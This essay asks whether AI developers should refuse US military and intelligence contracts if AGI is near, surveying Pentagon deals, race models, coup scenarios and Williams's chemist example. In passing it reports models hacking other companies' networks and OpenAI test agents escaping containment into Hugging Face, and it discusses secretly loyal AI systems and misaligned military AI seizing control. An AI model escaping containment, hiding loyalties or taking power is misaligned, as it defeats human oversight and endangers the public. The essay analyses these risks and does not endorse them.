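# Should AI developers refuse military and intelligence contracts if they believe AGI is near?

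## The question and what refusing can mean

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models say artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive within years. Most of them also sell those models to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Some of their employees think a company with that forecast should withhold its technology from these customers, at least until someone knows how to control it. Other people accept the same forecast but conclude that a democratic state needs the technology. The dispute is mainly American because most of the leading companies are American and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has bought from nearly all of them.

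### AGI, frontier developers and alignment

AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ, and two executives who both say AGI is near may mean different things. One may expect a system that can do office work without tiring, while the other expects one that can plan a military campaign better than a general staff. The more capable a developer expects AGI to be, the more it matters who controls it.

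A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes the firms it hires in nearly the same way (CDAO, 2025). The first of these firms were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok).

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, which nobody can yet guarantee. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests. When the user is a military, it may also intend something different from the developer. Even if a model were perfectly obedient, someone would still have to decide whose orders it should obey when a commander asks for something the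 developer has forbidden.

### What the contracts buy

Much of the work is ordinary office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where it wants more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors to use commercial models. The portal's version of ChatGPT helps with unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Almost 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The portal still lags behind what its users can buy for themselves. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

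Other contracts put models on classified networks, which carry secret work and have no link to the open internet. The supplier may be unable to see how the customer uses its model. The Pentagon wants AI on these networks to combine large amounts of data and support decisions in what the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists as "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations". Intelligence analysts can use a model to sift and summarise reports. Cyber operators can use one to find flaws in software, whether to repair their own systems or to break into someone else's.

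Targeting is closer to the use of force. The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which supports command and control and helps users identify military targets, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters in September 2026 that Maven's users had tried the frontier models ChatGPT and Grok inside it. Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven on 27 November, joining the US military and NATO's operational command as a customer. A developer whose model runs inside such software could end up serving armies it has no contract with.

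Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, are at the far end of the range. All four of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier developers list "autonomous systems" as an area of work, along with intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this wording casts doubt on the companies' declared limits. The phrase alone is weaker evidence than she suggests, since it would cover a driverless supply truck as well as an armed drone.

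The Pentagon also buys advice from AI companies. The Intercept sued and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. Under the contracts, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the dangers of their own future models and join tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers play through a crisis. The Pentagon can give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with combat commands. So a developer could keep its model out of every weapon and still influence how the Pentagon plans to fight.

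### Who supplies the Pentagon

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The ceiling does not show what the Pentagon paid. OpenAI's award had come first, and the trade site DefenseScoop reported that it covered prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains".

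On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies are OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. SpaceX now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out. The Pentagon calls all eight frontier AI companies, but Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly rent out computing. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform on 31 August.

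Anthropic is missing from the list (Reuters, *Pentagon reaches deals with top AI firms*, 2026). It had insisted on two usage limits, and in March 2026 the Pentagon used two separate laws to declare it a supply chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from defence contracts. A California court struck down one designation in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands unless it wins there. The administration urged the judges on 18 November to decline (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels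 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases.

The exclusion has not ended Anthropic's government business. On 27 October it announced a discount agreement open to federal, state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Meanwhile, the military has been replacing Claude. Michael said in early September that about 90% of classified work had already moved to other suppliers and that he expected to finish that month.

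### Five policies

Between signing everything and signing nothing a developer has several options.

1. Refuse everything. The developer takes no military or intelligence work at all, paperwork included. OpenAI came near this until 2024, when its terms of service still banned "military and warfare" use. Those words leave intelligence agencies unmentioned, so even this example falls a little short of total refusal.

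2. Refuse weapons and intelligence work only. Until 2025 Google ruled out the use of its AI for surveillance and for technology whose main purpose is to injure people. A rule of this kind leaves logistics, medicine and office software open.

3. Accept with usage limits. The developer sells to the military but forbids particular uses by contract or policy. Anthropic did so when it excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI claims the same for its current contracts, which it describes as barring mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

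4. Accept any lawful use while keeping technical controls. The developer signs an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use the model for every purpose the law allows, and relies on engineering for safety. Suppose a company keeps a filter that halts its model whenever the model strays from its assigned task, and only the company's own engineers can switch the filter off. The Pentagon chooses the purpose and the company guards against malfunction.

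5. Accept without conditions. Imagine a company that hands over the weights of its model (the numbers that make up the trained system), removes the model's tendency to refuse requests, and keeps no say afterwards. Oracle (2026) spoke only of "lawful use" when it announced its agreement and named no limits of its own, but a press release is not a contract and the agreement may hold conditions that Oracle left out.

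The third and fourth policies are hard to separate, because a filter that blocks something lawful the customer wants is a usage limit, whatever the contract calls it. The Pentagon may not tolerate much filtering either, since the appeals court counted it against Anthropic that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which policy a company follows. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites two reports on Google's agreement. According to The Information, it permits any lawful government purpose, while the BBC reported that it limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both reports could be true if the limits are non-binding statements of intent, or if they only repeat what the law already forbids. The Decoder, in *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals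 to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, guessed that the other seven suppliers had accepted OpenAI's terms. In the papers that the Pentagon released to The Intercept, OpenAI's amended contract has a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight", and the Google and xAI papers have no such section. That is weak evidence of a difference, because the Pentagon had not yet released those two companies' classified-network agreements.

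### Three arguments

The case for refusal, when it starts from AGI, runs roughly as follows.

- R1. If AGI is near, the models and working relationships that a developer gives the military today will help decide who controls AGI and what they do with it.
- R2. Nobody can yet make these models reliable enough for military work.
- R3. Once a model runs on a classified network, its developer cannot see or stop misuse.
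- R4. A developer that foreseeably helps someone else commit a grave wrong shares the responsibility for it. (Philosophers call this complicity.)
- R5. Nothing that the developer could achieve by taking part outweighs these dangers.
- So a developer that believes AGI is near should refuse.

Some former employees of AI developers hold versions of these premises. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued for R2 when she said the Pentagon was buying systems without proper assessment through the 2025 contracts, in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google in October 2026, told the BBC that the company's oversight was insufficient for safe use in military and classified settings, which is close to R3. His colleague Sofia Liguori left the same month because she no longer believed Google's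 technology would do society more good than harm, EconoTimes reported. Anyone who accepts R2 to R4 for weapons and surveillance but not for payroll software arrives at the second policy instead of the first.

A common reply grants that the work may be bad and denies that abstaining helps.

- A1. A developer has reason to refuse only so far as its refusal changes what happens.
- A2. Another supplier will do the same work about as well, on terms that are no stricter. (This is replaceability.)
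- A3. A developer that leaves loses whatever influence it had over how the military uses AI.
- A4. The example it sets has little effect on rivals, employees or lawmakers.
- So refusal achieves nothing, and may make matters worse.

AGI does not appear in this argument, but the belief that AGI is near still bears on it. If only three or four companies in the world can build AGI, A2 is harder to take for granted than it would be for a boot manufacturer.

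The remaining argument holds that taking part is right in itself, whoever else would do it.

- D1. A legitimate state may defend its people, by force if need be.
- D2. To do so it needs AI at least as good as its adversaries have.
- D3. If AGI is near, falling behind could be decisive, and no one could make up the loss later.
- D4. Those who can supply what a just defence needs may do so. On the stronger version, they must.
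- D5. Elected governments and the law, and not suppliers, should decide how the state uses force.
- So a developer may supply the military, or has a duty to, and should set no limits beyond the law.

D1 to D4 support taking part but do not settle the terms. Only D5 supports the last clause of the conclusion, so a developer can accept the rest of the argument and still insist on usage limits. OpenAI's position in its July 2026 principles is softer than D5. It says a company's role is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

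Events can test several of these premises. A2 is the easiest to test, because Google left a Pentagon project in 2018 and the Pentagon shut out Anthropic in 2026, and in both cases one can check who took over the work, how fast and on what terms. Michael's 90% is early evidence, though it comes from the official in charge of the replacement. The contract disputes of Anthropic and OpenAI bear on R3 and A3 because they show whether a supplier's limits hold when a customer objects to them. They also bear on A4, where the effect may be unwelcome. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the ruling against Anthropic would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. For evidence on R2 and D2, one can look at how models are used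 in actual operations and in war games.

R4, A1 and D5 are moral claims, and no event could confirm them. Philosophers test such claims with invented cases, such as a chemist who can take a weapons job that would otherwise go to someone more eager to do it. R1 and D3 are predictions about AGI, and no existing system meets every definition of it. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. Physicists had to decide whether to help build it before anyone knew whether it would work or who would control it.

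## A state-led AGI project: what the belief that AGI is near changes

Some people who expect AGI soon also expect the US government to take charge of building it. If they are right, a developer that turns down a Pentagon contract today may only be postponing its military work. If AGI arrives soon but the government does not take charge, private companies will own a technology that every military wants. Either way, the forecast bears on premise R1, that what developers give the military now will help decide who controls AGI, and premise D3, that a state which falls behind could never catch up.

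### The Project and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by 2030. The companies could work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with it, so the project would not require formal nationalisation.

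Aschenbrenner thinks a private company cannot safely hold such a system. He argues that the company's chief executive could use it to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the government's own weapons in check. A company also could not stop Chinese spies from copying its model. Competing companies cannot easily stop for three months when a safety test looks bad, while a single project with a clear lead can use part of that lead to be more careful.

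He admits he is not confident a government would manage this well, but he trusts start-ups less. His main claim is a forecast that the state will step in whether or not anyone likes it. He adds that sooner is better because officials will need a couple of years to learn the technology and secure it. A developer that believes him has a reason to start working with the Pentagon now.

Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he has a financial stake in his own forecast. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the dates rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) records his warning that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and outsiders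 can hardly tell whether the leaks happened. His larger forecast is still open. The Pentagon has brought eight companies onto its classified networks by contract, which looks something like the Boeing arrangement, but those companies remain competitors.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a project of this kind would provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They criticize a similar plan from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which wanted a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that satellites would spot the site and that many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Beijing would also have reason to stop the work, since everyone would be in danger if the Americans lost control of their AI, and China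 would be at their mercy if they kept control.

China would spy on a US AGI project, then tamper with its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power and cooling, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists and want both governments to stabilise it by agreeing on steps of escalation and ways to inspect each other's data centres.

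The same three authors want AI-enabled weapons and a careful use of AI in command and control, so their paper is not an argument for refusing military work. A developer that followed their advice could sell drone software to the Pentagon but should stay out of a secret rush to superintelligence. MAIM does put suppliers at some risk, because it depends on rivals being able to tell a threatening project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. If a developer does secret military work in its ordinary data centres, the two become harder to tell apart, and a nervous rival might attack a data centre that poses no threat.

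### Who expects AGI soon

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay, "We are so close to these models reaching the level ..." (quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026). In 2024 he had called AGI possible by 2026 or 2027, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which collects several such forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that human-level AI would take five to ten years, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had said it would take years and perhaps a decade.

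In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. These calls suggest that their supporters think AGI is near, since people do not usually ask to slow a technology they expect to be decades away. But executives also benefit when investors and governments believe their product will soon change the world.

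Others expect a longer wait. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Davidson and colleagues cite, the median dates fell between 2047 and 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI. The survey predates most of the models now on sale, and researchers' answers may have changed since. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that nobody is certain superintelligence is possible. In *AI wars*, a Hindustan Times columnist describes a split in the industry between people for whom the race to superintelligence is everything and people who would rather spread good-enough AI through the economy.

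A developer can evaluate a contract without first deciding whether AGI is near. If it sees a one in four chance of AGI during a five-year agreement, it already has to consider what the agreement would mean in that case.

### Armies that need no soldiers

The most distinctive argument for refusal is that AI might let a handful of people, or one person, take over a state. Davidson and colleagues describe how this might happen even in an established democracy.

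1. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials to carry out illegal orders, and they sometimes refuse.
2. Competition with other states pushes armies to replace people with AI systems and robots, perhaps in a hurry.
3. The leader, or whoever controls the training, makes these systems loyal to himself, openly or in secret.
4. He can now act without anyone's consent. He may need only a small part of the forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.
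5. Strikes and civil disobedience no longer threaten him because machines do the work, so he can stay.

A coup could happen even if nobody planned one at the outset. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The supplier trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but no one decides which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. An any-lawful-use clause leaves a similar gap because it does not settle who decides what is lawful when a president and the courts disagree.

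Secret loyalties could reach an army's AI systems indirectly. Suppose a company has AI systems do most of its research, and its chief executive makes them secretly loyal to him. Those systems can build the same loyalty into the next generation, which builds it into the one after. Eventually an army buys a system with this loyalty, having tested it and found nothing wrong.

All this requires AI that beats the best human experts at planning and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. Nothing on sale today can do this, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to try. Still, their argument gives R1 a specific mechanism, since a developer that automates an army removes people who might have refused.

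Believing that AGI is near does not mean a developer should refuse military contracts. Davidson and colleagues think an AI with a secret loyalty would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company, so refusing to supply the military would not reduce that danger. They advise developers to include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. If the careful developers all refuse, the army will have fewer suppliers and perhaps weaker rules. That is a good reason to prefer usage limits to total refusal, if the customer accepts them.

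Amodei's reply is about competition between states. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, use it to secure military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join. If someone is going to hold decisive power, he would rather it be a democracy than the Chinese Communist Party. In his 2026 essay, he added that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

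Much of the argument depends on the exception, because a lead by democracies protects people against a foreign autocrat but not against a president who turns the same systems on his own country. Someone who accepts both Amodei's case and the danger of coups will probably want to supply the military but forbid certain uses.

### A faster race behind closed doors

Military customers might also make AGI itself more dangerous. A state that fears defeat offers money and favours to whoever builds the strongest model. Developers respond by moving faster and testing less. The state then classifies what goes wrong, so researchers elsewhere cannot learn from it, and nobody outside knows enough to object. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would leave less time and fewer resources for alignment work, and encourage secrecy that makes public debate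 harder.

Fear of losing can also lead people to accept more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept only three chances in a million that the first atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that volunteers who had fallen behind in a simple race game chose unsafe development more readily. This result is consistent with the worry, though defence officials may behave very differently from volunteers in a game. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that a desperate military developer might even use its AI to overthrow its competitors by force.

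The Pentagon already treats the race as a fact. Its AI strategy memo of January 2026 uses the phrase "In the AI arms race" in a passage on system architecture, as Singh (2026) points out in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. But the contracts awarded in 2025 were too small to change the plans of a company that spends billions on data centres. Political favour could matter more, for example if the government exempted a military supplier from a safety law.

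The standard answer is that rival states do not abstain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a number that measures how fierce the rivalry is. If that number is one and both states start with a capability of 10, each has a security of zero. If one then pauses while the other advances to 12, the paused state's security falls to minus two, even though its own capability hasn't changed. Each state therefore keeps going, even if both would be safer if both stopped.

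Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, called AI a race that the United States cannot lose, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues, who cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Even Fortune 500 companies now run Chinese models to save money, according to the Hindustan Times column.

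This is fair evidence that Chinese companies are competing and that their models are useful, but it doesn't show what the Chinese armed forces do with AI. D2, the premise that a state needs AI at least as good as its adversaries have, depends on how those forces use AI, which neither Meink's warning nor Wu's plan establishes.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the reasoning for racing. When one state races, its rival becomes more likely to race too, so a state cannot choose its best response as if the rival's speed were fixed. If Beijing speeds up because Washington did, the claim that "they will do it anyway" is partly false. The extent to which it is false depends on how closely each side watches the other and whether either would believe that the other was holding back.

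### What the race models add

The best-known attempt to make this dispute precise is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

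A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By cutting its safety a little, by ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also costs something: the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

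*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or at 1 if that comes to more than 1.

When μ = 1 and enmity is complete, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, *s* falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

The formula helps judge Aschenbrenner's Project because the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Merging American companies leaves fewer teams but probably makes the contest with China more bitter. Five companies with an enmity of 0.5 run a 60% risk, and merging them into two national projects with an enmity of 1 lowers it to 50%. But if there are four companies with an enmity of 0.4, the same change raises the risk from 37.5% to 50%. So even in this simple model, we can't tell whether a national project is safer or more dangerous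 without knowing how hostile the companies were before the merger.

Secrecy surprisingly lowers the risk in this model. The risk is 50% when neither of the two bitter rivals knows either side's capability, but 67% when each knows its own or both know both. This is because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take chances. Armstrong and colleagues caution against favoring secrecy in general, since it also makes trust harder to build.

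Newer models change the assumptions. In one by Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe can cost a state more than it could gain by winning the race. Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. When catastrophe looks bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to take advantage. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its logic does not depend on their motives, but its results depend on the 15% figure, which nobody can measure.

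Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible once the stronger company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable and restraint is, even without a regulator. Secrecy does harm here because a company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds something similar for companies that can stop only once. In dangerous conditions, each would stop if the other did, but when they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop.

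Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies. They go from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the figures illustrate how racing raises the risk and do not measure the real danger. He also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no speed limit, so in his model it does not slow anyone down.

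The players in these models choose how fast or how safely to build. Refusing military contracts does not by itself change either, since a developer could refuse them all and train its next model just as quickly. Refusal would matter in the models only if it made the prize smaller or the rivalry less hostile. One company's refusal might have a small effect on either, and Gan's result suggests that a rule covering all companies would have a much larger one.

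### A misaligned system inside the armed forces

A model can be dangerous to a military even if competition with other states never speeds up. Suppose a developer trains a system whose goals differ from the intended ones and doesn't detect the difference in testing. Under a contract, the military puts the system on its networks, gives it passwords and data, and in time lets it direct weapons. Units come to rely on it and lose the skills to work without it. When it acts against orders, switching it off would leave the country exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the later steps as a slow surrender of control through small decisions that each save time or money.

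The early steps have already happened. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, according to Népszava. Senator Richard Blumenthal told reporters that the Pentagon faces the same danger. The agents were working on an assigned task, so the case is better evidence of weak containment than of hidden ambition.

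This danger can also arise in a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post of the Davidson report, points out that a plotter would have to trust his AI to seize power and could hardly use people to check it at the same time. A misaligned system could help him and then keep the power for itself.

How much refusal helps depends on how capable the system is. Keeping a moderately capable system off weapons networks removes its easiest way to do great harm. A superintelligent system might break into those networks from outside, in which case refusing the contract would offer little protection. Refusal on these grounds is therefore most valuable just before and just after AGI, when systems are capable enough to be given access to weapons networks but not yet capable enough to break into them.

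Supporters of military work reply that the armed forces will use AI anyway and need people who understand how it fails. Aschenbrenner, who doubts that the government would be competent, wants officials to start learning years ahead for this reason. If the most safety-minded developers leave, the Pentagon will get its advice from the others.

That is a strong argument for giving advice, but a weaker one for selling models. The 2025 contracts already pay companies to forecast the dangers of their systems and to join crisis exercises. A developer could offer only those services, though the government might not listen to a company that doesn't also sell it models. However, a supplier has an interest in calling its own product safe, which a government institute with its own engineers would not have.

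### Terms that outlast the model

A contract signed for one model may end up applying to a more capable one. Suppose a developer agrees to let the Pentagon use a system that summarises reports. The agreement covers later versions too, or the analysts come to depend on the system so much that withholding the next version becomes very hard. Three years later, a new version can run a hacking campaign by itself, and the same permission now covers a use that nobody had in mind when they signed.

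In March 2026, a user of X asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether OpenAI's contracts would compel it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI if it built one. According to SoylentNews, she said no and added, "We control which models we deploy." If she is right about the contracts, OpenAI has the most important protection on this point. But she was speaking about the present, and an answer on social media isn't binding. The January memo could weaken that protection. It calls for systems whose components the Pentagon can swap at commercial speed, and if components are routinely replaced that quickly, there is little time to renegotiate before a much stronger model is installed.

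The government may be able to compel a developer to work for it even if the developer refuses a contract. The Defense Production Act lets the president designate critical goods for which companies must accept government contracts. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which Fortune called "a sort of soft nationalization" in an article reposted by SoylentNews.

Full nationalisation now has advocates as well. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned that companies that take people's office jobs and also spurn the military will bring nationalisation on themselves. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely "on the current trajectory". On the left, Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that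 oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. He later clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wants to expropriate the owners, not rescue them. Writing for the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer replies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technology brings calls for political control, always in the name of safety or security.

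I think refusal can still matter even if the state will get the technology anyway, for two reasons. First, the government can order a company to hand over a model, but it can't force unwilling researchers to come up with good ideas, and they can resign. Second, a refusal that ends in seizure at least makes the decision public. To seize a model, a president has to use a law, face the courts and explain himself to Congress, none of which a quiet contract with broad terms requires.

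### As the date comes nearer

Imagine two developers with the same five-year contract in front of them. One expects AGI in three years and the other in twenty.

A developer that believes AGI is near has more to fear from broad contract terms, since they would probably cover AGI. It also has less reason to hope that laws against AI-enabled coups, or reliable tests for alignment, will arrive in time. Yet the case for supplying the military is stronger too, because if a lead of a few months could be decisive, a democracy that waits may never catch up. A developer that expects AGI later has less reason for either worry, because its country could fall a year behind and still catch up. People who think AGI is near can therefore disagree about military work more fiercely than people who think it is far off.

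If the terms are broad, the first developer may be wise to propose a narrower contract that lasts a year, names the models it covers, and requires the developer's consent for each new one. If the Pentagon will not sign it, the case for refusing becomes much stronger.

If AGI is near, arguments for slow change become weaker. One company might refuse contracts to set an example, hoping that rivals, voters and eventually a treaty will follow. Another might take part to change military habits from within. Either plan could work over twenty years but has little chance of working in three. The position "not until alignment is solved" also becomes harder to defend, because the developer would be asking its government to wait through the very years that the developer predicts will be decisive.

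Roussel and colleagues find that greater certainty about whether superintelligence can be built encourages states to race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger encourages restraint. News that AGI is close may increase both certainty and the sense of danger. Which has more influence on governments will depend on whether they see AGI mainly as a weapon or as a hazard.

Bargaining power also shifts as AGI approaches. The government wants AGI more and becomes more willing to use compulsion, but the few companies able to build it become harder to replace, and their researchers gain leverage by threatening to leave. The researchers may later lose this leverage. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be doing most of their work by the time superintelligence arrives, and a government or a chief executive would then no longer need their consent.

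## The chemist who would be replaced: the ethics of taking part

A developer that turns down a military contract can usually expect a competitor to sign it. The work then goes ahead, perhaps with fewer precautions, and the developer has lost the chance to influence it as well as the money. Philosophers argued about this problem long before armies bought AI, and their usual example is a chemist who would be replaced if he refused a job.

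### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the example in 1973, in an attack on utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall. *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged text of that attack, describes George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George is in poor health, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if George declines, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

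A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right. He pairs George with Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but denies that the answer is obvious.

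Williams objects mainly to the reasoning that leads to these answers. To a utilitarian, a death Jim causes counts the same as one he could have prevented, so people are as responsible for what they let others do as for what they do themselves. Williams thinks each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. George has made opposition to chemical weapons part of who he is. A utilitarian asks him to treat that commitment as one preference among millions, and to set it aside because a stranger's ambitions have changed the calculation. Williams thinks someone who could do this would lose his integrity, in the sense of unity between his convictions and his conduct.

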